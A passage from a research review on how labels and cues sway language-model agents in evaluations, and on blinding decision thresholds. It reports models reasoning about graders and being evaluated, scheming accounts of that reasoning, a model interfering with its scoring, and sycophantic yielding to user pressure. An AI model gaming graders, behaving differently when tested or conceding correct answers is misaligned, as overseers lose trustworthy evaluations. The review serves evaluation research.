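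The models still usually changed their decisions when the relevant evidence changed. When the researchers altered the decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score from 672 to 700, the models gave the new correct answer 82% of the time. The failures were concentrated in two grade appeals that depended on the quality of documents, while in four of the financial and medical cases the models succeeded at least 97% of the time.

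The original prompt included several aids to help the models resist the story. It marked the story as inadmissible, told the models to ignore it, and included a rule against considering hardship. Chun and Elkins removed these aids one after another. Without the instruction to ignore the story, the shift was +1.0 point. When they also deleted the hardship rule and placed the story among the facts of the case, the shift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. None of the shifts was statistically significant, so the aids were probably not the main reason the models resisted the story, although the last interval is compatible with a modest effect.

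Familiar cut-offs do not seem to explain the results either. In a smaller test, three models decided every case correctly under unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723. This rules out reliance on the usual 680 only for applicants scoring between the two thresholds, since the decision is the same under both for everyone else. Still, the results suggest that the models were using the rule they were given.

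The clarity of the cases is a more plausible explanation. A score of 672 falls below a threshold of 680 whatever else the applicant writes. The researchers also tried three cases with no definite answer, where the overall shift was +2.3 points. The shift was +8.2 points in one of them, a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. That result is too uncertain to show an effect, but it suggests that one might appear in cases that require this kind of judgment.

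The refund study supports the explanation that a label has more influence when the evidence leaves the decision open. Yao and colleagues tested 72 further requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied when it saw no past cases. Switching the recorded decisions moved approval by 4 points on these requests, compared with 11.5 points on the close calls in the same test. Both figures are low because the past cases were near-copies of other requests, and such cases have less influence.

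Some text can still change a model's decision when the right answer is clear. gpt-oss-120B gave answers it had recognised as wrong when the prompt named the conformity experiment. When Chun and Elkins also added an instruction to approve regardless of the rules, the approval rate rose from 34% to 85%. Two of the eight models approved everything, while Claude Haiku 4.5's approval rate hardly changed. Most models followed the instruction, which expressed what the prompt writer wanted, even though the cases were just as clear. The hardship story had expressed only what the applicant wanted.

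### Which labels moved which models?

The labels with the largest effects either gave the agent a direction or told it how others had decided. A model that responded to one kind of label did not necessarily respond to another, so an evaluator who finds that a model ignores one irrelevant phrase learns little about how it will treat others. The name of an experiment shifted gpt-oss-120B by more than 80 points, yet the same model followed the purchasing rule whichever verb was used. Grok complied fully when the verb was "expects" but almost never when it was "recommends". Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted both the hardship stories and the instruction to approve, while the later Haiku 5.5 shifted by 31 points when the recorded decisions changed.

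None of the four studies put different labels on the same threshold. The credit score threshold stayed at 680 while the story changed, and the purchasing rule applied above $1,000 in every version. The board policy set a standard, and five models clearly failed to follow its arithmetic, but the researchers introduced it with only one wording. It is therefore still unknown how much adding the label "strict" to an unchanged threshold of "at least 0.6" would change an agent's decisions. The size of the other effects is a reason to measure this one rather than assume it is small.

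## Why would a language model act on what the experimenter seems to want?

The name of an experiment or a few recorded denials can change a language model's decisions, even though the model is not paid to take part and meets no experimenter it could try to impress. Several mechanisms could produce this behaviour, and more than one may operate in the same model.

### Habits from ordinary training

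Developers usually use human feedback to train a model to follow instructions. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) outlines the common method. People judge the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

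People rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who asks for a quick summary probably wants a short one, and a model that guesses this gets a better rating than one that writes three pages. Training therefore strengthens the habit of inferring unstated wishes, which would also lead a model to read "strict review" as a request for fewer approvals. Wang and colleagues suggest that too much of this training can make a model fit its answer to what seems to be expected instead of reasoning about the problem, and they liken this to the experimenter effect in economics. They do not test this, but one could do so directly by giving a model the same files before and after its instruction training and checking whether the label effect grows.

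Sycophancy means agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. It can come from the same feedback, because raters tend to favour answers that agree with them and the reward model learns this preference. In a post on its alignment blog, Anthropic says that exploiting such biases in reward models is one contributor to sycophancy. Wang (2026) studies auditing agents in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* and reviews experiments in which users kept disputing a model's answers. Training on human preferences made the models more sycophantic, while larger size and more reasoning training made them more resistant. If sycophancy explained a label effect, the effect should weaken when the label comes from someone other than the user.

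A model can recall published experiments without any feedback, and such recall may partly explain why gpt-oss-120B conformed once the prompt named the Asch experiment. Wang and colleagues warn that multiple-choice options may also trigger memories of training text, or let a model work out a study's purpose. They gave four models five decisions from economic games and found that a list of options changed the average answer significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. But the options mostly came in steps of five points, and GPT-4o had accepted offers as low as $1 in every open-ended run of one game. The list did not include 1, so some of the change was unavoidable and is not evidence of recall.

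A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Stated values, revealed habits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this recognition to the way developers train models and says that ethical benchmarks leave "a trail of breadcrumbs". An agent that thinks it is being tested for caution may reject more files, while one that thinks it is being tested for helpfulness may approve more. To show that recognition affects behaviour, an evaluator would have to remove the signs of a test, keep the task the same and find that the behaviour changes.

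### Learning to reason about the grader

Much recent reinforcement learning uses tasks scored by a program or another model. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms a representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation or a monitor in everyday use. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

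*Demand characteristics*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this can develop without any misaligned goal, meaning an aim of the model's own that conflicts with what its developers intended. The argument has four steps:

1. A model learns from its training text how developers train and test models.
2. During reinforcement learning, it sometimes uses this knowledge to reason about how its answer will be scored.
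3. When the scoring is imperfect, for example because it favours confident answers over correct ones, this reasoning earns higher scores on average.
4. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned high scores more common.

The model never has to want a high score. The essay compares this to dopamine, which reinforces behaviour even in people who know nothing about brain chemistry. If the scoring matched the developers' intentions exactly, reasoning about the grader would give the model no advantage, and the third step would fail.

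In principle, even a small advantage in success rate can make reasoning about the grader much more common over training. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts include such reasoning, that these succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, and that in each round the model learns to imitate its successful attempts. The odds that an attempt includes such reasoning then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after 14 rounds more than 20% of attempts include it.

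The essay applies the argument to a published training run. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI examined an experimental model early and late in reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. The share of runs in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, although nobody had trained it to do so. This fits the argument, but the figures do not show that the reasoning earned higher scores. The model may have mentioned evaluation more often just because its reasoning had become longer. Comparing scores with and without such reasoning, at the same stage of training, would provide better evidence.

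According to the essay, Apollo Research and OpenAI interpret the behaviour as a form of scheming, in which the model has its own goals and reasons about tests to protect them. The two accounts predict different behaviour outside tests. If knowledge of evaluations drives the reasoning, it should fade when nothing suggests an evaluation, or when the model has good reason to believe that nobody is evaluating it, whereas a scheming model would keep pursuing its goals. The published run can't show which account is right, because the model was always in settings that resembled evaluations. The essay also concedes that some episodes, in which the model tried to interfere with its scoring, fit either account.

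*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives another explanation, that the model's goal is reward itself. Redwood Research considers this plausible because the goal is simple and the model doesn't need to reason about how reward serves some other end. *Demand characteristics* rejects the idea that the model wants reward. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect something else, so evidence of reward-seeking in this sense does not settle the dispute.

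Contributors to LessWrong also disagree about how well reward-seeking describes current models. In the discussion around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side argues that everyday users do not see models always pursuing reward, and that models that did would be less trustworthy than the ones people know. A critic replies that models do adapt their behaviour to seek rewards, and that evidence of this is accumulating across models. Both sides could be right if models reason about graders mainly when something suggests that a grader is present, as *Demand characteristics* predicts. That would be a problem for evaluators, because the behaviour would be most common in the tests meant to measure how a model normally acts.

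The essay accepts that a sceptic could call all this sophisticated instruction-following or sycophancy. It proposes training a model on documents that describe how an evaluation works, then giving it a task whose requirements conflict with what the evaluation rewards. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, another LessWrong post, describes a method that also changes what a model believes. In the comments, a reply to a question about sycophancy suggests that the method could be used to study other dispositions. For a labelled threshold, a researcher might train one copy of an agent to believe that graders reward rejections and another to believe that they reward approvals. If the copies then made different decisions on the same files under the same threshold, the likely reason would be their beliefs about the grader.

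### Users who are right and users who are wrong

If a model changed its answers only to please the user, it would do so equally often whether the user was right or wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models, using exam questions that a model had answered the same way four times in a row, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then insisted on the correct answer if the model had been wrong, and on an incorrect one if it had been right.

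Here a hit is a concession to a user who is right, and a false alarm is a concession to one who is wrong, so a negative c means that the model concedes readily. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

| Pressure | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (a request to double-check) | 2.8% | 0% | 0.86 | 2.29 |
| Authority (claims of expertise) | 60.8% | 6.7% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
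| Persistence (the same demand repeated) | 82.6% | 24.7% | 1.61 | −0.13 |

Luna's discrimination (d′) was similar under authority and persistence, but its criterion was much lower under persistence, so repetition made it more likely to concede whether the user was right or wrong. This may be partly because the persistent user had up to five turns and the expert only three. The d′ for the neutral condition is uncertain because Luna never gave up a right answer there. Unlike the other messages, the neutral request also didn't propose an alternative answer that Luna could check.

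These figures suggest that Luna isn't acting purely from a wish to please. Llama 3.3 70B looks much more like a model that simply yields, since it conceded in 96% to 100% of conversations under every kind of pressure, whether or not the user was right. But Luna's figures don't prove that it recognised valid corrections because, as Basta and colleagues point out, the questions a model gets wrong may differ in difficulty from those it gets right. A model that is less sure of its wrong answers will abandon them more easily whatever the user says.

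More forceful wording added little. Both GPT-6 models conceded less often when the statements were stronger, and Orne suspected that obvious cues can backfire in a similar way. Citing a textbook was more effective, even though the models could not look it up and the books cited against right answers did not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up 55% of its right answers when the user merely disagreed and 97% when the user cited a book.

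Basta and colleagues also gave Luna a standard of evidence in words. The instruction was to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to re-check an answer, and to change the answer only if the re-check or a sound argument supported the change. Under authority pressure, Luna then gave up 0.7% of its right answers instead of 6.7%, but also only 31.9% of its wrong answers instead of 60.8%. Its criterion rose from 0.60 to 1.40, while d′ showed no reliable improvement. Luna may have become more cautious in general in response to the instruction's tone. The low rate of corrections could equally come from following the rule, because Luna had already given the same wrong answer four times and an actual re-check would often have produced it again.

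In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents. They were allowed to change the email address on an account only if a system message reported that the user's identity code was valid. Llama never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations, and neither did four other models. Ministral 3B, a small model, made it without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user had claimed authority. A clear rule and a reliable system message were apparently enough to stop Llama from giving in, although it had abandoned nearly every answer under the same kinds of pressure. How easily an agent abandons its answers may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will follow an explicit, checkable rule.

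### A superior who hints at promotion

Wang's audit study varied who applied the pressure and what they offered. An agent played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a reserve in a client's accounts, such as the amount to set aside for unpaid bills. The client had recorded a lower figure than the audit team expected. A follow-up message then said that the partner in charge, a colleague, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer considered the agent's estimate too high or too low. It added that no further information was available. Wang tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for a total of twelve settings.

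The partner's disagreement moved the average estimate significantly in nine settings, and the colleague's and the external reviewer's each did so in seven. When the client's financial officer pushed for a lower figure, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not lower their estimates in any trial. Sonnet was especially sensitive to rank. On a scale where 100 is the distance between the client's figure and the audit team's, its final estimates differed by 51 points depending on whether the partner called them too high or too low, compared with 5 points for the external reviewer.

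In some versions, the partner added that promotions were coming up and that the agent was the front runner, or the client's financial officer mentioned a job opening and praised the agent's work. Other versions instead included an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about a meeting moved to Thursday. Neither hint increased yielding in any setting. Across the partner's and client's messages combined, the hints reduced movement towards the challenger's view by 5.8 points compared with the irrelevant sentence. They also raised the share of trials in which the agent referred the matter upwards by 41 percentage points, and the share in which it named a threat to independence by 59 points. The client's job hint prompted more of these warnings than the partner's promotion hint, which Opus never described as a threat.

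The drop in yielding is harder to interpret than the rise in referrals and warnings, because both hints also praise the agent. An earlier version of the irrelevant sentence said the partner had found the working papers in good order, and this praise alone reduced yielding. Compared with that sentence, the hints reduced yielding significantly in only four settings.

A wish to please whoever is speaking cannot explain these results, since a promised reward should then have made agents more compliant. But the speaker in a prompt is not the experimenter. Auditing codes list a job offer from a client as a standard threat to independence, so an agent that recognised a textbook ethics case might infer that the experimenter hoped to see it resist, and refuse the client to please the experimenter. It could also simply be applying auditing rules from its training text. Wang does not try to explain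 the models' behaviour, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

The agents also responded to evidence. When Wang supplied three documents supporting the client's explanation at the start, the first estimates in ten of the twelve settings were 20 to 70 points closer to the client's figure. The same agent can therefore both respond to evidence and defer to a superior.

### Can a system without motives show demand effects?

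Experimental economists try to keep subjects from guessing what a study is for. Wang and colleagues include this among the standard principles of their field but doubt that it carries over fully to language models. They think these principles exist to get truthful answers from people, while a model samples its output from probability distributions learned in training and makes no subjective decision. They add that a model may have no utility function of its own, and so less reason than a person to misreport. *Stated values, revealed habits* similarly suggests that the word "values" may be a misleading metaphor from human psychology.

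If this is right, Orne's "good subject" is a poor description of a language model, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a probability distribution to want an experiment to succeed.

But cues can still affect a model that samples from a distribution, because the distribution depends on the prompt. In the same paper, assigning the models a persona, such as an occupation or an age, significantly changed 100 of 280 average decisions in economic games, but none of 112 measures of how consistent their choices were. Wang and colleagues also accept that models may infer an experiment's purpose from the answer format and act accordingly, so they are more sceptical about models' motives than about whether cues can have effects.

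An evaluator can define the problem by behaviour alone. If the word "strict" would have lowered approvals by the same amount whatever the files contained, the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the agent held each file to a higher standard. This is true whether the agent wanted to help, had learned to anticipate graders or was continuing a familiar pattern of text. Orne also defined demand characteristics in terms of cues, without mentioning motives.

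A behavioural definition of demand effects must be limited to cues that suggest what the experimenter expects or hopes for, and the behaviour should follow the cue's meaning. Otherwise, the definition could cover every change in a model's answers when someone relabels two options or reorders a list. If approvals fall when a threshold is labelled "strict" and rise when it is labelled "lenient", and synonyms have the same effect, the agent is responding to what the words suggest. Unpredictable changes with each new wording would show only that the agent is unstable.

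The sceptics' point about motives matters in practice because remedies that work on a person's motives may have no equivalent for a model. Experimenters pay human subjects so that honest choices are worth more to them than pleasing the experimenter. Wang and colleagues could only describe hypothetical payments to their four models, and doing so did not substantially change how consistently the models chose. Evaluators will probably prevent demand effects more successfully by changing what the agent can read than by trying to change its motives.

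## Can the threshold be hidden from the agent?

If a label alone can change an agent's decisions, the obvious remedy is to hide it. A threshold, or decision standard, is blinded if the evaluator hides its name, purpose or place in the experiment from the agent, or applies it outside the agent.

### Who has proposed blinding, and who has tried it

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose a form of blinding for simulated societies, in which many language-model agents interact so that researchers can study group behaviour. They name demand characteristics as a threat to this research, and two of their six principles address it: agents should not know the hypothesis, and their instructions should not prescribe the behaviour under study.

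They also tested this by rerunning five published simulations with revised designs. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, agents were originally instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Deleting that instruction cut the share of agents who believed the false story from 56% to 33%. In another simulation, agents passed a message along a chain, each instructed to relay it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from its original meaning faster.

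Zhou and colleagues regard the accuracy in the original chain as an artefact of the prompt. But an agent that takes more care when asked for accuracy is following a standard, and removing the standard and the cue together can't show which one affected its behaviour. To blind a threshold, an evaluator has to hide the cue while still giving the agent a standard to apply.

None of the five simulations involved a decision threshold, but some of the threshold experiments described earlier used a form of blinding. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated only the costs in some prompts, Bin Tareaf stated only the payoff for rejecting an offer, and Liu had a fixed statistical test make the final decision. None of these experiments tested both a labelled threshold and a blinded version of it on the same cases. Liu came closest because the agents also applied a 5% rule themselves, but the fixed test used different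 months of data.

### Four degrees of blinding

The table shows how an evaluator could blind the "strict" file review to different degrees. Every version corresponds to a threshold of 80%.

| What the evaluator does | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| No blinding | "This is a strict review. Approve a file only if you are at least 80% confident that it is fit for use." |
| Drops the name, keeps the number | "Approve a file only if you are at least 80% confident that it is fit for use." |
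| Replaces condition names with neutral codes | "Apply rule K7 to the files in folder K7. Rule K7: approve a file only if you are at least 80% confident that it is fit for use." |
| States only the costs | "Approving an unfit file costs $500. Sending a file to a colleague for checking costs $100. Approving a fit file costs nothing. Approve each file or send it for checking, keeping the average cost as low as possible." |
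| Collects a probability and applies the threshold afterwards | "For each file, give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is fit for use." |

If the evaluator removes the threshold's name, the evaluation still tests whether the agent compares its confidence with a stated number. This also gives the simplest measure of the label's effect, because the evaluator can run the same files at 80% with and without the word "strict" and compare the decisions. However, the agent can still infer from the number how strict the threshold is meant to be.

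Evaluators can also use neutral codes to test the agent's use of a stated number. These codes are useful when folders, logs or tool outputs must carry some name for the condition. Arbitrary codes such as "K7" are safer than "A" and "B" or "1" and "2", which suggest a comparison or an order. The evaluator should also swap the codes between thresholds from run to run, so that any reaction to a particular code averages out. A code may still make the agent suspect that other rules exist, so it is better to keep codes out of the agent's sight where the software allows.

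Stating only the costs tests whether the agent can work out the cut-off (here 1 − 100/500, or 80%) and apply it. The prompt no longer directly reveals how many approvals the evaluator expects, but a large cost can sound like a warning. The evaluator can test for this by multiplying both costs by ten, which leaves the threshold at 80%. An agent that works out the threshold should decide as before, while one that reacts to the size of the loss will probably send more files for checking. Raising only the cost of checking, from $100 to $200, lowers the threshold to 60%, so the agent should approve more files even though the prompt mentions more money.

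Asking the agent for a probability removes the label effect, because the agent reads the same prompt whatever the threshold is. The evaluator can also apply any number of thresholds to one set of answers. If the agent gives a file a 70% chance of being fit, the evaluator approves it at a threshold of 60% and rejects it at 80%. But because the evaluator makes the comparison, the result doesn't show how the agent itself would use a threshold. This method tests only whether the agent's probabilities separate fit files from unfit ones and match how often the files turn out to be fit.

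This may be the best arrangement for a company that only wants good decisions about its files. It is less suitable for a multi-step agent, which also decides when to stop searching, which results to trust and when to ask for help. An evaluator can't easily move all of those decisions outside the agent.

### What the agent assumes when the prompt is silent

The main objection to blinding is that a model unaware of the experiment's design may change its assumptions about the rest of the situation when the treatment changes. George Gui and Olivier Toubia raise this objection about simulated human subjects in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*.

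Their example is the effect of price on demand. They varied the price of each of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice its regular price in eleven steps. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer in a grocery store looking at the product at that price, and asked whether it would buy it. The prompt included no other prices.

Gui and Toubia used separate prompts to find out what the model assumed about the rest of the situation. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for a competing brand and for the customer's last purchase, and a later expiry date. These are reasonable guesses about ordinary shops, where an expensive product often sits among other expensive products. But in an experiment, only the price of the one product is supposed to change.

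A 12-pack of Coca-Cola normally cost $8.26. The model might assume that a rival brand costs $8 when Coca-Cola costs $8.26, and $15 when Coca-Cola costs $16.52. Doubling the price would then make Coca-Cola only slightly worse value than its rival, so the simulated customer would have little reason to stop buying it. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that customers hardly care about price.

The researchers asked 991 people in the United States the same questions. As expected, people bought less as prices rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the unusual case of a price of zero.

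Adding the missing details to the prompt helped only up to a point. When the prompt fixed the rival's price at $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about other things too, so stating the rival's price gave it too much weight. Another test started with 14 demographic details about each person. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced the average error from 0.225 to 0.097, but adding further traits raised it again to 0.193.

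Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. The same prompt can be read as asking what a customer does when an experimenter sets the price at $16.52 or when the price happens to be $16.52. The answers differ because in the second case the price is also evidence about the shop. No model, however capable, can answer both questions correctly if they produce the same prompt.

One remedy is to tell the model how the survey was designed. The revised prompt explained that the survey drew each price at random from a given range, and that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the randomisation. For GPT-4o mini, this cut the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates from 53.2 percentage points to 39.7. A constant guess of 50% would have done better than the original predictions, since it can never be more than 50 points off. Across the GPT models tested, up to GPT-4.1,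 stating the design reduced the error by 1% to more than 60%.

Stating the experimental design in the prompts still lowered the error after GPT-4o mini was trained on some of the human answers and tested on other kinds of product. The error was 0.134 when both the training and test prompts left out the design, and 0.113 when both stated it. When the training data also included irrelevant Amazon purchase records, the error was 0.233 without the design and 0.120 with it.

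The untrained model's improvement may not come entirely from stating the design, because the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. A prompt that changed the role without describing the randomisation would separate the two effects.

### The same problem with a threshold

An agent that reviews files could draw similar conclusions from a decision threshold, although it is not simulating a customer and Gui and Toubia did not test thresholds. If the prompt asks for 95% confidence without giving a reason, the agent may assume that the files are medical records, that mistakes have serious consequences or that many of the files are bad.

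An assumption of this kind can change the agent's confidence as well as its cut-off. Suppose the evidence in a file is four times as likely to come from a fit file as from an unfit one. An agent that assumes half of all files are fit should be 80% confident that this one is. If a demanding threshold leads it to assume that only a third are fit, it should be 67% confident. An agent that makes the first assumption at a threshold of 60% and the second at 75% would therefore approve the file at 60% and reject it at 75%.

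An evaluator who had already measured the agent's confidence at 80% would see it reject a file that clears both thresholds. The agent has made a sensible inference from an unexplained number, though its behavior looks like demand compliance. Removing the threshold's name and purpose may make such inferences more likely, because the agent has less information about why the number is high.

Gui and Toubia's remedy would be to tell the agent that the evaluator picked the threshold at random between 50% and 95%, and that it carries no information about the files. The agent would then have no reason to think that a high threshold means worse files. But this also reveals that the evaluator is varying the threshold to see what happens, and any capable model can guess the expected result. The disclosure therefore strengthens the cue about the experimenter's intent that blinding was meant to remove.

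The evaluator can partly solve this by telling the agent the relevant facts but not the design. The prompt could say that about half of the files are fit for use and describe what happens after a mistake, in the same words at every threshold. The agent may give these facts too much weight, as the simulated customers did with the rival's price, but that should affect all the thresholds about equally. The evaluator could also run one version that conceals the design and another that states it. Similar results would suggest that the agent's guesses about the files and the evaluator don't matter much. Different results would show that at least one of these kinds of guess matters, but not which.

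The objection about demand characteristics does not apply when the evaluator collects probabilities from the agent and applies the threshold afterwards. The prompt is the same for every threshold, so the agent's assumptions can't change with the threshold.

### When the agent has to work out the incentive

A prompt that states only costs creates a separate problem, because the agent must work out what they imply. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that could read off the best action with models that had to infer it.

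Five Qwen and DeepSeek models each had to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the different parts of a question had influenced their answer. An auditor could check a rating by changing that part of the question three times and counting how often the answer changed. The model lost points according to the squared difference between its rating and the share of those three trials in which the answer changed.

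The best report depended on how the auditor chose what to check. Under a proportional rule, the auditor was more likely to check parts with higher ratings and never checked parts rated zero. Under a fixed rule, the auditor was equally likely to check any part, whatever its rating.

Suppose that changing one part of a question alters the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. Three trials cannot give a share of exactly one half, so the honest rating loses 0.083 points on average when the auditor checks that part. Under the proportional rule, a model can avoid every check, and therefore every loss, by rating every part zero. Under the fixed rule, a rating of zero loses 0.333 points on average when the auditor checks that part, so the honest rating is better.

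The models chose from a list of ready-made reports, including an honest one, one with every rating at zero and one with every rating high. In one version, the prompt listed the expected reward beside each report. The models then followed the incentive almost perfectly, choosing the all-zero report under the proportional audit rule and the honest report under the fixed one. In the other, the prompt described the audit rule and asked the models to work out which report would earn the most. They adapted to the rule much less and chose the honest report much less often.

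The near-perfect result does not show that the models understood the audit rule, because the prompt with listed rewards told them to pick the highest number shown. The weaker result is more relevant to blinded thresholds, since an agent that receives only costs also has to derive the best action from a description. Zhang and colleagues had even told the models that their objective was to maximise the reward, so the models did not have to guess it.

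This makes a null result under blinding hard to interpret. Suppose that changing the labelled threshold from "lenient: at least 60%" to "strict: at least 80%" lowers approvals by 40 files, but making the same change through costs lowers them by only 5. The difference of 35 could reflect demand compliance, or the agent may have applied the stated threshold properly but failed to derive the same threshold from the costs. Such a failure is realistic, since Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to a stated cost ratio until it reasoned at length.

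The evaluator can test separately whether the agent can do the calculation, for example by asking whether it is cheaper to approve or to check a file with a 70% chance of being fit. If the agent gets such questions wrong, its failure to respond to costs in the review is not evidence that it was trying to please the evaluator earlier.

An agent that calculates the threshold correctly when asked may still not think to calculate it during a review. A useful extra condition gives the costs and states that they imply a threshold of 80%, without calling it strict. If the agent responds to this version but not to the costs alone, it probably has trouble deriving the threshold. But the stated number may also have acted as a cue, so the evaluator still needs to check which files changed.

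### Models that recognise the experiment

Blinding fails if the agent can work out the purpose of the experiment from what it can still see. Zhou and colleagues collected the prompts of 34 published simulations and asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to infer what each simulation was designed to study. Human annotators counted a model as recognising the experiment only if it named the social phenomenon and correctly described how it works. On average, the models did so for 47.6% of the simulations. GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B reached 53%, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest rate, 38%.

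The models often recognised classic experiments that the human annotators missed, so an evaluator should not conclude that a prompt is safely blinded because colleagues can't tell what it is for. Recognition also varied greatly between simulations, from some that all five models recognised to others that none did. The three simulations that met all six principles mostly took place in large environments with many possible actions, which made their purpose harder to see. An evaluator could copy this by making approval decisions one part of a longer job that also includes sorting and summarising the files.

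A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not think about it during the task. A simulation in which three agents repeatedly decide whether they are friends or enemies provides some evidence that recognition affects behaviour. A well-known theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider predicts that such groups settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original version, which listed everyone's relationships, 60.7% of the groups were balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In a revised version, where agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, only 34.4% were balanced.

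The citations are good evidence that some agents were applying the theory deliberately. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the revised version also withheld facts that the agents needed. An agent can't side against its friend's enemies if it doesn't know who they are. As with costs, the blinded task was harder, which may explain some of the drop.

### Leaks from outside the prompt

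An agent often reads more than the prompt the evaluator wrote. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) asked language models to judge whether actions proposed by an agent were dangerous. Yang searched the prompts for 17 banned terms that could have revealed the study's purpose and found none. But the coding assistant that ran the models had added a list of titles from its memory of the project, and these titles named the two conditions under which Yang was collecting judgements.

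Yang collected the judgements again without the leaked list. On one set of 189 cases, the three models repeated their earlier verdicts 85%, 92% and 95% of the time, and the main conclusions did not change. The list contained no hypothesis or correct answers, so its small effect is unsurprising. An agent in a threshold experiment would learn more from a list that included "strict_condition", and the evaluator would not find it by searching their own prompt.

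Removing every telling word may not hide the threshold either. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, gave language models descriptions of clinical trials with the drug's name and description removed, and an automated search confirmed that no words from the name remained. A language model could still identify the class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, because the disease, the outcome measured and the rules for choosing patients made some drugs much more likely than others.

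Similarly, in a file review, removing the word "strict" may not hide the condition from the agent if only the strict version includes a long checklist, a warning about past errors or an extra field for justifying approvals.

### Why not just ask the agent?

Asking an agent directly may not show whether it was aware of the task's purpose. Asking before the task suggests that the task is a test, and asking afterwards may lead the agent to work out the purpose only then. A denial is also unreliable. In Nichols and Maner's human experiment, participants who had heard the hypothesis denied knowing it, and a model may likewise have learned that denial is the expected answer.

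Asking the agent whether a label influenced its decision is no safer. Zhang and colleagues compared models' ratings of how much each part of a question had influenced their answers with how the answers changed when that part was altered. On questions about social stereotypes, the models often rated people's identity as less important than these changes suggested. The method may exaggerate the gap, because swapping two people's identities can also change which answer is correct. Still, an evaluator who relies on an agent's own account may miss an influence that comparing conditions would reveal.

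### A check that evaluators can use

An evaluator can run four checks before relying on a hidden threshold, putting any questions to fresh copies of the agent so that the answers can't affect the review.

1. Save everything the agent reads in each condition, including system instructions, memory, folder names and tool outputs, and compare the conditions line by line. Only the intended difference should remain.
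2. Cover up that intended difference, such as the threshold number or the costs, and have fresh copies guess which condition the remaining text came from. With two equally common conditions, guessing gives 50% correct. In 100 independent guesses, 60 or more would be right only about 3% of the time by chance, so a score that high suggests a leak.
3. Show other fresh copies the full text and ask what the evaluator expects to find. Count a guess as correct only if it gives the direction of the effect, for example that approvals will fall.
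4. Test separately whether the agent can calculate the right action from the costs, or compare a given probability with a threshold.

The guesses in the second check should come from runs with different files, because a hundred guesses about the same text are not independent. A high score in the second or third check shows that a cue is available, but the agent may not have used it. A low score is reassuring but not conclusive, since an agent working through hundreds of files may notice things that a copy answering one question misses. The copies should also be the same model as the agent. Zhou and colleagues screened their revised prompts with GPT-4o and discarded any whose purpose it could identify, but a newer agent might recognise a test that GPT-4o missed.

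If these checks find no leak, the evaluator can run the labelled and blinded versions on the same files and interpret the blinded result as follows.

| | Decisions change under the blinded threshold | Decisions do not change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the calculation | The effect does not depend on the label, and it supports genuine sensitivity if the files that switch lie between the two thresholds | The earlier effect probably depended on the label or on seeing the number |
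| The agent can't do the calculation | Something else changed the decisions, such as the size of the costs or a cue that the checks missed | The result does not distinguish demand compliance from missing competence |

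## What can paraphrased and mismatched labels show?

An evaluator who can't reliably hide a threshold can leave it visible and change the words around it. They can word the same standard in many ways and check whether the agent's decisions stay the same. They can also pair a number with a label that doesn't fit it, such as calling a 90% threshold "lenient", to see whether the agent follows the label or the number.

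### Many wordings of one standard

A paraphrased threshold is one decision standard worded in several ways. In the file review, the evaluator could write "Approve a file only if you are at least 80% confident that it is fit for use", or "A file passes if your confidence that it is fit for use is 80% or higher". If an effect appears with only one wording, it is evidence of how agents respond to that wording, but only weak evidence of how they respond to the threshold itself.

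The wordings must have the same meaning, and small slips can change it. For example, "more than 80%" excludes a file at exactly 80%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what prompt variants should keep constant: the task or scoring rules, the content inserted into the prompt, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method.

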